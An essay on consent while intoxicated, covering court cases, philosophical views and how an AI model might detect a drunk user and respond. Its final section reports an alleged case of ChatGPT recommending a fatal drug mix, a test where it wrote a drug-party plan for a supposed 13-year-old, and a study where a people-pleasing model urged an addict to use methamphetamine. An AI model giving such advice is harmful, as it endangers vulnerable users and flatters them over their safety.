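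The judges held that "capacity to consent may evaporate well before a complainant becomes unconscious". A person who can still choose and who agrees has consented, even if she would have refused when sober or regrets it the next day. The judges declined to tie capacity to an amount of alcohol. An expert in the case had estimated the student's blood alcohol at 60 milligrams per 100 millilitres, below the driving limit of 80, although the estimate didn't allow for her vomiting.

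English courts ask whether a drunk woman was able to choose, regardless of how she became drunk. By contrast, Ryan, whom Director quotes, found that about two thirds of American states held a man liable for rape by intoxication only if he had given the woman the drink or drug. Minnesota dropped that condition in 2021.

The standards differ largely because mistakes about capacity have different consequences in each setting. A seller who couldn't have known that his customer was drunk has a fair claim to rely on her signature, and a court can usually order the return of the goods and the money. A doctor has no such claim, since he is there for the patient's benefit and can often wait until the patient is sober. Nobody can undo unwanted sex, which is a reason to require clear capacity. But a rape conviction can mean life in prison, so the prosecution must also prove that the accused did not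 reasonably believe the other person consented, and a jury may acquit him even if it thinks he should have waited.

### Responsible for the window but not for the yes?

Suppose Nadia gets drunk and breaks a neighbour's window. She has to pay for it, and being drunk is no excuse. If she then agrees to something foolish while still drunk, it seems inconsistent to say that being drunk excuses her from the agreement.

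Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, makes this argument about sex. The law convicts a drunk man who has sex with a woman he knows is unwilling, because it assumes that he could still reason about his duties and act on them. Hurd thinks it must make the same assumption about a drunk woman who invites sex. Her argument still allows that someone can be too drunk to consent. She expects anyone too drunk to guide their conduct by reason to also be too drunk to form the intention that most crimes require, so that person could neither consent nor be held responsible for those crimes.

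Wertheimer (2001), in *Intoxicated Consent To Sexual Relations*, thinks a drunk person can be responsible for their actions without being able to give valid consent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Drunken Consent to Sex and Personal Responsibility* (2015), a blog post on his article, sets out two replies to Hurd. First, criminal responsibility requires very little mental ability. A guilty person need only have intended the act or been reckless about it, and very drunk people can do either. Wertheimer thinks that releasing someone else from a duty, as consent does, needs "a deeper expression of the agent's will". Second, someone can be responsible for an act without bearing all its consequences. A cyclist who rides without a helmet has taken a risk, but the public or an insurer may still pay for his treatment.

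Director sides with Hurd. He thinks that if Nadia gets drunk and cheats on her husband, she owes him an apology, and that it would be odd to blame her for sex to which she couldn't consent. The example shows only that her yes can count for some purposes. Her husband's complaint is about what she did to him, which is a separate question from whether the other man wronged her by accepting her yes. Making Nadia pay for the window protects her neighbour from her, and doubting her yes protects her from other people. Both rules put the burden on the person who might do the harm, so a legal system can consistently hold both.

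Director also argues that intoxication in the gray area doesn't undermine consent. He considers ways it might, such as impaired reasoning, weakness of will, or acting against a strong sober conviction, and for each one finds a sober person with the same fault whose consent is valid. Angry people, for example, reason badly but can still give valid consent. A hungry vegetarian who has been drinking and asks for a hamburger isn't wronged by the friend who hands her one. But a drunk person may reason badly, lack self-control and forget her convictions all at once, and examples that isolate each fault can't show that the combination is harmless.

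### Choosing the rule beforehand

Wertheimer leaves open the possibility that drunken consent is valid. Philosophical Disquisitions' *A Rawlsian Approach to Intoxicated Consent to Sex?* (2015) describes three things he would consider: how much is at stake compared with the burden of getting better consent, the harm of each possible mistake, and whether better consent is feasible. A surgeon shouldn't amputate a leg on the basis of a form signed by a drunk patient, who could sign it sober tomorrow, but few people would object if the surgeon put a tongue depressor in the patient's mouth.

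Wertheimer would set the standard by asking people while they are sober which rule they want to apply to them when they are drunk. Gamblers who enjoy drinking at the table might accept a rule that holds them to losses of a few hundred dollars but not to the loss of a house. People might similarly want some drunken consent to sex to count, because they enjoy drinking and sex together. If most people bitterly regret a certain kind of drunken decision, that is a reason to choose a stricter rule, but one person's regret the next morning doesn't cancel consent that was valid when she gave it.

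The test has a gap because people may not agree on a rule. Wertheimer himself does not arrive at a policy. An assistant that serves one person has an easier task than a legislature, because it only needs to know what that person would choose.

### Support instead of full autonomy

In an interview published by the University of Oxford (2026), Quill Kukla, who has written about consent under limited autonomy, says people will go on having sex when they are a little drunk, a little high or very tired. Kukla thinks a person needs, at a minimum, to be able to express what she wants, understand what the other person wants, hold back from something she decides against, and respect a wish to stop. Whether that is enough depends on where she is and who she is with.

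The abilities of a person with dementia may vary with tiredness, stress and company, so Kukla proposes training partners to recognise her better days and notice when she is uncomfortable. Private, comfortable rooms in nursing homes would help too. Some of this also applies to people who have been drinking. A woman at a party with a friend who will take her home if she wants to go is better able to refuse than a woman alone in a stranger's flat, even if they have drunk the same amount.

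If the partner of a woman with dementia had to wait until she regained full capacity, she would never have sex again, which is a strong reason to support her in deciding now. A drunk person usually loses only a few hours by waiting. Support therefore matters most when a person would lose a lot by waiting, and a friend who encourages a drunk person to go ahead may be worse than no friend.

### What have researchers measured?

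Few studies have given people alcohol or drugs and then scored their capacity to consent. Researchers have more often tested people with a diagnosis. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* used the MacCAT-CR interview on the four abilities to test people with a substance use disorder. They averaged 20.1 out of 26 for understanding and 5.0 out of 8 for reasoning. Most could consent to research, and their capacity did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. This is evidence against presuming that an addicted person can't decide, but it doesn't show how well that person can decide while intoxicated.

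Laboratory studies with measured doses usually test only one part of decision-making. *“Free won’t” after a beer or two* gave 20 young men vodka and orange juice, aiming for a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, to study how well they could stop themselves from acting. *Alcohol unleashes homo economicus by inhibiting cooperation* gave people alcohol or a placebo before they made decisions worth up to $65. Neither task required participants to understand a proposal and apply it to their own lives. The 0.05 percent target was also slightly below the expert's estimate for the student in Bree's case, so results at that level are weak evidence about people who are very drunk.

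Some psychologists think alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most obvious, an effect they call alcohol myopia. In experiments that MacDonald and colleagues published in 1995, drunk and sober people were about equally opposed to drink-driving in general. When the question supplied an excuse, such as having only a short way to go, the drunk people became less opposed. Yet Director notes that they knew they would drive worse than the average person. They seem to have kept some awareness of their own state but lost sight of reasons the question didn't mention. If the same happens with an assistant, a drunk user's answer will depend more than a sober user's on how the assistant words its request.

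### A pizza, a message and the savings

Nadia is at home after several large glasses of wine. Her typing is poor, but she makes sense. Over half an hour, she tells her AI assistant to order a pizza, to message her former partner that she still loves him, and to transfer her £20,000 savings to a friend who has been drinking with her all evening and wants to open a bar.

| Account | Pizza | Message | Savings |
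|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Binding | No contract involved | Binding unless her friend had reason to know she couldn't understand the deal or act reasonably |
| Mental Capacity Act | Go ahead | Go ahead if she can weigh the consequences; otherwise wait | Wait if she can't weigh the risks, which is likely |
| *R v Bree*, by analogy | Valid if she can choose | Valid if she can choose | Valid if she can choose |
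| Hurd | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Wertheimer | Valid | Depends on the rule she would choose sober | Not valid |
| Kukla, by extension | Valid | Valid with enough support | Doubtful without a good deal of support |

All the accounts allow the pizza order. Hurd's also allows the transfer, provided Nadia is still sober enough to be held responsible if she broke a window. That is hard to accept when she could make the same transfer sober the next morning. She might be able to recover the money under contract law because her friend could see how drunk she was, but he may have spent it by then.

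Wertheimer's three considerations can go into the formula used earlier for acting on uncertain consent. Let *p* be the chance that Nadia would agree sober, *H* the harm if she wouldn't, and *D* what she loses by waiting until morning if she would. Assume that she then gives a true answer. Acting tonight is better only when

*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*).

The calculation leaves out the action's total benefit because she can still have most of it tomorrow. A pizza is worth much less the next morning, so let *D* be 10 and *H* be 5. The assistant then needs only a one in three chance that she would agree. For the message, with *D* at 1 and *H* at 20, it needs about 95 percent. For the savings, with *D* at 1 and *H* at 1,000, it needs 99.9 percent, and no assistant could be that sure she would agree when she is misspelling her friend's name.

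The message is the closest case. Nadia may have been trying to write it for months and know she will never dare to when sober. If so, the harm to her of waiting is far greater than 1, and she might want a rule that lets her send it. But she might also have sent three like it before and regretted each one. Her consent also covers only her own interests. If her former partner has asked her not to contact him, the message may wrong him whether she is drunk or sober.

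The size of a payment isn't decisive either. If Nadia were locked out on a January night and told the assistant to pay a locksmith £200, the same slurred yes should be enough, because she would lose a great deal by waiting until morning.

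## How could a system recognise intoxication, and what should it do?

The sums about Nadia's pizza and savings assumed that her assistant knew she was drunk. In practice it would have to infer this from her words and spelling, and perhaps from her voice or her phone's sensors. Drinking is also different from losing capacity. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, makes a similar distinction for drivers. It defines "drunk driving" as driving at or above the legal alcohol limit, while alcohol-impaired driving can happen below it too. An alcohol sensor would also miss cannabis, ketamine and sleeping pills.

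### What gives a drunk user away?

The simplest evidence is what the user says. If Nadia types that she is very drunk, the assistant should generally believe her, because sober people seldom claim to be drunk except as a joke. A denial is much weaker evidence. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* reports tests of a car sensor in which volunteers over the American driving limit of 0.08 percent were unaware of it and often said they would feel comfortable driving.

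A user's writing is weaker evidence of intoxication. For *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk-Texting* (2016), Joshi and colleagues collected 2,435 tweets that their writers had marked with hashtags such as #drunk, and 5,644 other tweets by the same people. They removed the hashtags and trained a program on the words, spelling mistakes, capital letters and similar features. It classified 78.1 percent of the tweets correctly, but labelling every tweet sober would have scored 70 percent. On 510 new tweets it scored 64 percent, and three human readers averaged 68.8 percent. The program caught half of the drunk tweets and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the sober ones.

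Some of the labels were also wrong. One tweet marked as drunk was about a bag lost the night before. Unlike this program, an assistant can compare tonight's messages with hundreds of Nadia's earlier ones. It might also have access to her typing speed and errors, which *Alcohol Use Disorder in the Age of Technology* lists among the signals that phones can use.

Brian Suffoletto and colleagues detected intoxication from speech in 2023 with much higher accuracy, 98 percent according to Newswire's *Smartphones and Smart Speakers May Be Able to Detect Alcohol Intoxication*. About twenty adults read a tongue twister into a phone, drank alcohol, and then read another every hour for up to seven hours. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces and compared features such as pitch with breath test results. But the dose was meant to make people very drunk, according to the Center for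 Technology and Behavioral Health's *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has had three glasses of wine. PsyPost's *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (2024) adds that the speakers all used English and cooperated, whereas people outside a laboratory often try to sound sober.

Other speech tests have gone less well. In a 2011 contest that used recordings of more than 150 German speakers, the best program was right about 70 percent of the time. In 2025, researchers used 636 recordings of tongue twisters spoken by people who were either sober or had an alcohol level of 0.15 percent. Their best program reached an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1, a measure that falls when a program misses drunk speakers or flags sober ones.

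Suffoletto had also tested whether a phone could detect intoxication from the way a person walks. In a 2020 study, he and his colleagues gave 22 adults enough vodka to reach an alcohol level of about 0.2 percent, strapped phones to their lower backs, and had them walk ten steps, turn and walk back every hour. Data from the phones' motion sensors identified readings above 0.08 percent about 90 percent of the time.

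Apps that run on people's own phones are a better test than a phone strapped to the spine, because few people carry one that way. One of these apps, AlcoGait, collected movement data in the background and asked users the next day how much they had drunk. It then tried to sort them into groups who had had up to two drinks, three to six, or more, according to *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco*. *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework* reports that AlcoGait was 70 percent accurate and that later researchers raised the figure to 89.45 percent. Someone who had more than six drinks may not remember the number, so the answers used to check the app may be wrong. *Virtual Breathalyzer* instead used a police breath test on 30 customers of three bars, who wore a wristband and carried a phone. Its program could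 detect every drunk customer while wrongly flagging 4 percent of the sober samples, but 30 people are too few to show how well it would work with thousands.

Breath is the most direct of these signals. The car sensor measures it within seconds and without a mouthpiece, and its readings closely followed the volunteers' blood alcohol from zero to 0.22 percent. Wearable sensors can measure alcohol in sweat, but their readings often lag behind blood alcohol by an hour or more, so the money could be gone before a sensor detected Nadia's last glass.

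### Who looks drunk without drinking?

Programs that detect drunkenness from a person's walk work much like programs that detect Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and recovery from a stroke. A man whose stroke left him with slurred speech and an uneven step could repeatedly fail both the voice and walking tests while sober. People whose accent was missing from the training recordings might also fail more often, as might people typing in a third language.

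A system could also mistake fatigue for intoxication. *Voice Stress Analysis*, a review of research on speech, describes recordings of the captain of the Exxon Valdez, the oil tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Around the time of the accident, he spoke more slowly and made more errors than he had 33 hours earlier. These changes are consistent with reports that he had been drinking, but also with a bad night's sleep. A jury acquitted him of operating the ship while intoxicated.

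Comparing people's speech and movement with what is normal for them would prevent many of these mistakes. The man who had a stroke would be flagged only when he sounded different from usual. This method wouldn't help a new user, or a nurse whose typing gets worse at the end of each night shift. It would also require the company to keep samples of how everyone normally talks and walks.

### Two drunk users in a hundred

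Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 sessions involve a drunk user, and that a detector is right 90 percent of the time for drunk and sober users alike. It flags 180 of the 200 drunk users and 980 of the 9,800 sober ones. About 16 percent of the people it flags are drunk, because sober users far outnumber drunk ones. Age checks restrict many adults for the same reason when few users are children. The table shows how the result changes with the detector and the setting.

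| Drunk sessions | Detector | Drunk users flagged | Sober users flagged | Share of flagged users who are drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Right 90% of the time | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 2% | Right 98% of the time | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 2% | The tweet classifier | 100 | 2,744 | 4% |
| 20% | Right 90% of the time | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

The last row might describe a Saturday at midnight. An assistant that takes the hour into account will make fewer mistakes overall, but more of them will involve people who work at night.

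A second test also helps. If it is right 90 percent of the time, 162 drunk users and 98 sober ones fail both tests, and the share of flagged users who are drunk rises to 62 percent. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Tiredness affects both speech and typing, so a tired but sober user who fails a speech test is likely to fail a typing test too.

### Does the checking need consent?

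The assistant has to read the messages Nadia sends it, but her permission to read them doesn't cover using them to build a profile of how she types when sober. It also doesn't cover turning on a microphone or motion sensor to judge her drinking, which goes further still. The company would also acquire a record of her drinking, which an employer, an insurer or a lawyer in a custody dispute might want. That record may well count as health data, and European law generally requires explicit consent or another special justification for handling such data.

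The assistant should therefore ask for her consent while she is sober, and separately from its terms of service. She might agree to the typing check but refuse the microphone. A microphone in her kitchen would also pick up her guests, who have not consented. The phone could do the checking itself, without sharing the result with the company, and delete the result the next morning.

Some of the people who drink most will refuse, which is a real drawback of asking. But an assistant can protect them without knowing what they have drunk, for example by holding any large payment to a new recipient until the next day, whoever requests it. That rule would stop Nadia's transfer, and also the transfer of a sober pensioner whom a swindler has spent all afternoon persuading. However, people who know exactly what they are doing would have to wait too.

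### What should the assistant do with a suspicion?

The first detector in the table flags about 5.4 sober users for each drunk one. A response is worth making only if the good it does a drunk user is more than 5.4 times the harm it does a sober one. Asking a question easily meets that condition in most cases, but locking someone out of her account until morning usually doesn't.

| Response | Cost to a sober user | When it might suit Nadia |
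|---|---|---|
| Ask her to restate the request | A few seconds | She wants to message her former partner |
| Delay it | A night's wait | She wants to transfer her savings |
| Take only reversible steps | Part of the benefit comes later | She wants to tell her friend she may invest |
| Decline | The whole benefit, unless she can do it herself | She wants the assistant to start her car |
| Call for help | An unwanted ambulance | She can hardly stay awake and her breathing is slow |

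The assistant should word its questions carefully, since a drunk person's answer may depend heavily on what the question mentions. "Shall I send the £20,000?" makes it easy to just say yes. Asking Nadia what she would live on if the bar failed lets her show that she has thought about it, and a confused answer is better evidence of incapacity than a spelling mistake. The assistant should not remark on the user being drunk, because that would insult most of the people who see it.

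Questions also work better early. Suffoletto told Medical Xpress (2023) that reminding people of their own drinking limit can help as they start drinking, but that such measures work less well once they are very drunk. By then a delay is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the user reasoning well. The assistant could save the message to her former partner and show it to her at ten the next morning.

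If the system declines a request, it should tell Nadia, so that she can use her bank's own app or call a taxi. Starting the car is different from the other requests because it endangers other people on the road, and Nadia can't consent on their behalf.

An assistant needs the most evidence when it calls for help without asking. A user who stops replying at two in the morning has probably fallen asleep. But if a friend types that Nadia can't be woken, or that her lips are turning blue, the assistant should tell the friend to call an ambulance at once, without waiting for a detector, and make the call itself if it can and the friend won't.

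### May Nadia bind herself in advance?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name. It is a form of precommitment in which someone else agrees to ignore what the person says later.

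Some people with severe mental illness do something similar by writing a psychiatric advance directive while they are well, stating which treatments they would accept or refuse during a future episode. A self-binding directive also asks doctors to treat them even if they resist at the time. Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder and found that 82 percent supported self-binding directives. Many explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The Netherlands gives these directives legal force, while American states differ on whether a patient can cancel a directive during an episode.

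Google offered a much milder device in 2008. Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature, made people solve a few sums before they could send an email late on a weekend night. The sums were a crude test of sobriety because the result also depended on how good someone was at arithmetic. They also couldn't show whether the sender really wanted to write to, say, a former partner. But solving them delayed the email, and the feature ran at set times, so Google didn't have to judge who was drunk.

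Joshi and colleagues considered it a limitation that users have to turn on tools like this, and thought that continuous monitoring would help more. It might catch more messages, but turning the feature on is also how a person consents to it, and monitoring that nobody asked for would lack that consent.

Is it fair for sober Nadia to overrule drunk Nadia? Sober Nadia understands the risks better and will live with the consequences for longer, but drunk Nadia is the one making the request now, and she may know something her earlier self didn't foresee. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. Fearing he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the young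 man she had promised, as though her husband were now somebody else.

Many people will sympathise with the older man, who has had decades to think and is able to decide. Drunk Nadia has a weaker claim, because she has had only half an hour to think and has drunk a bottle of wine. If the assistant holds the money overnight, she can still send it in the morning. A contract that binds her for one night is therefore much easier to defend than the nobleman's, or than a directive that could keep a patient in hospital for weeks.

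A rule that a user sets in advance still needs some exceptions. If Nadia has told her assistant to block all spending over £100 after midnight, it should still pay a £200 locksmith when she is locked out on a January night. She should also be able to cancel the rule, but with a delay, so that a cancellation she makes at midnight takes effect at noon. A change that makes the rule stricter could take effect at once. The rule also depends on her having consented freely, because if her boyfriend pressured her into writing it, the assistant would be enforcing his wishes.

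### A car that decides without asking

A drunk driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk, so there is a better reason for a machine to overrule him than to overrule Nadia about her savings. In 2023, 12,429 people died on American roads in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule, due in November 2024, requiring new cars to have technology that detects a drunk or impaired driver and can "prevent or limit" driving. The technology has to work passively, so the driver doesn't blow into a tube or agree to each check.

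NHTSA explained the delay in a February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. The agency had found no product on the market that detects alcohol both accurately and passively. Americans take about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency expected that even a system that was right 99.9 percent of the time could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes.

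Simple multiplication gives a higher figure. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. If every car had a detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time for both drunk and sober drivers, the detectors would correctly stop about 127 million trips a year and wrongly stop about 227 million, so nearly two thirds of the drivers stopped would be sober. Carmakers are worried even by false alarms on one in 10,000 trips, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. On NHTSA's count of trips, that would be about 62,000 false alarms a day.

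The agency also has to decide what the car should do. Refusing to start is fairly safe if the car is parked at home, but stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* objects that the law requires no appeal for a driver whose car wrongly refuses to move, and lists tiredness, medicines and diabetes among the likely causes of false alarms. Warning the driver first and allowing a second test would avoid some of these errors.

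Privacy is the other main objection. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie has called for breath-testing locks in the cars of convicted drunk drivers instead of monitoring everyone. The head of the industry group developing sensors with the government answered that the sensors' data would never leave the car. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) says that the law does not authorise remote shutdown or the sale of drivers' data, and cites an insurance institute's estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. Massie's proposal would not cover drivers who have never been caught, and some of them will kill somebody the first time they drive drunk.

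Congress is divided over whether to fund the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against withholding the money. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would withhold it and allow the government only to study the technology. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 October, reported that the rule was still at the pre-rule stage. Carmakers would generally have two to three years to comply once NHTSA issued a final version, and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, notes that nothing is compulsory until then.

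### When the user asks about drugs

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea from kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of the two drugs and alcohol killed him.

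According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer Nelson's questions about drugs. On the day he died, it allegedly "actively recommended" the mixture (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)) and suggested adding Benadryl, an antihistamine that also causes drowsiness. Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose* reports that ChatGPT had recorded that he had a substance abuse problem and had warned him about alcohol. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that the model is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Nelson's mother told Congress in September 2026 that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi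 (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, better detection of intoxication would hardly have helped, because Nelson had told ChatGPT what he was taking. His consent to the risk would have been invalid because he lacked information, regardless of his capacity that night.

Tests give firmer evidence of what chatbots will say, but not of what happens to real users. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old boy and got ChatGPT to write an hour-by-hour party plan that mixed alcohol with ecstasy and cocaine. In the therapy simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model trained to please users told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

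OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution give guidance on suspected minors and on adults who take legal risks, but neither has comparable guidance for users who are drunk or drugged. In August 2025, OpenAI discussed a similar case, in which a user feels invincible after two nights without sleep and thinks he can drive around the clock. It said it was working on having its model explain the danger and suggest rest.

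People who work in harm reduction argue that someone who is going to take a drug anyway is safer with accurate information than with a refusal. A chatbot can give that information without helping anyone plan a dose. It can say that sedatives, opioid-like drugs and alcohol can together stop a person's breathing, ask what the user has taken, and tell him to call an ambulance or a poison line if he has mixed them. The warning does a sober user no harm, so the chatbot doesn't have to work out who is intoxicated before giving it.
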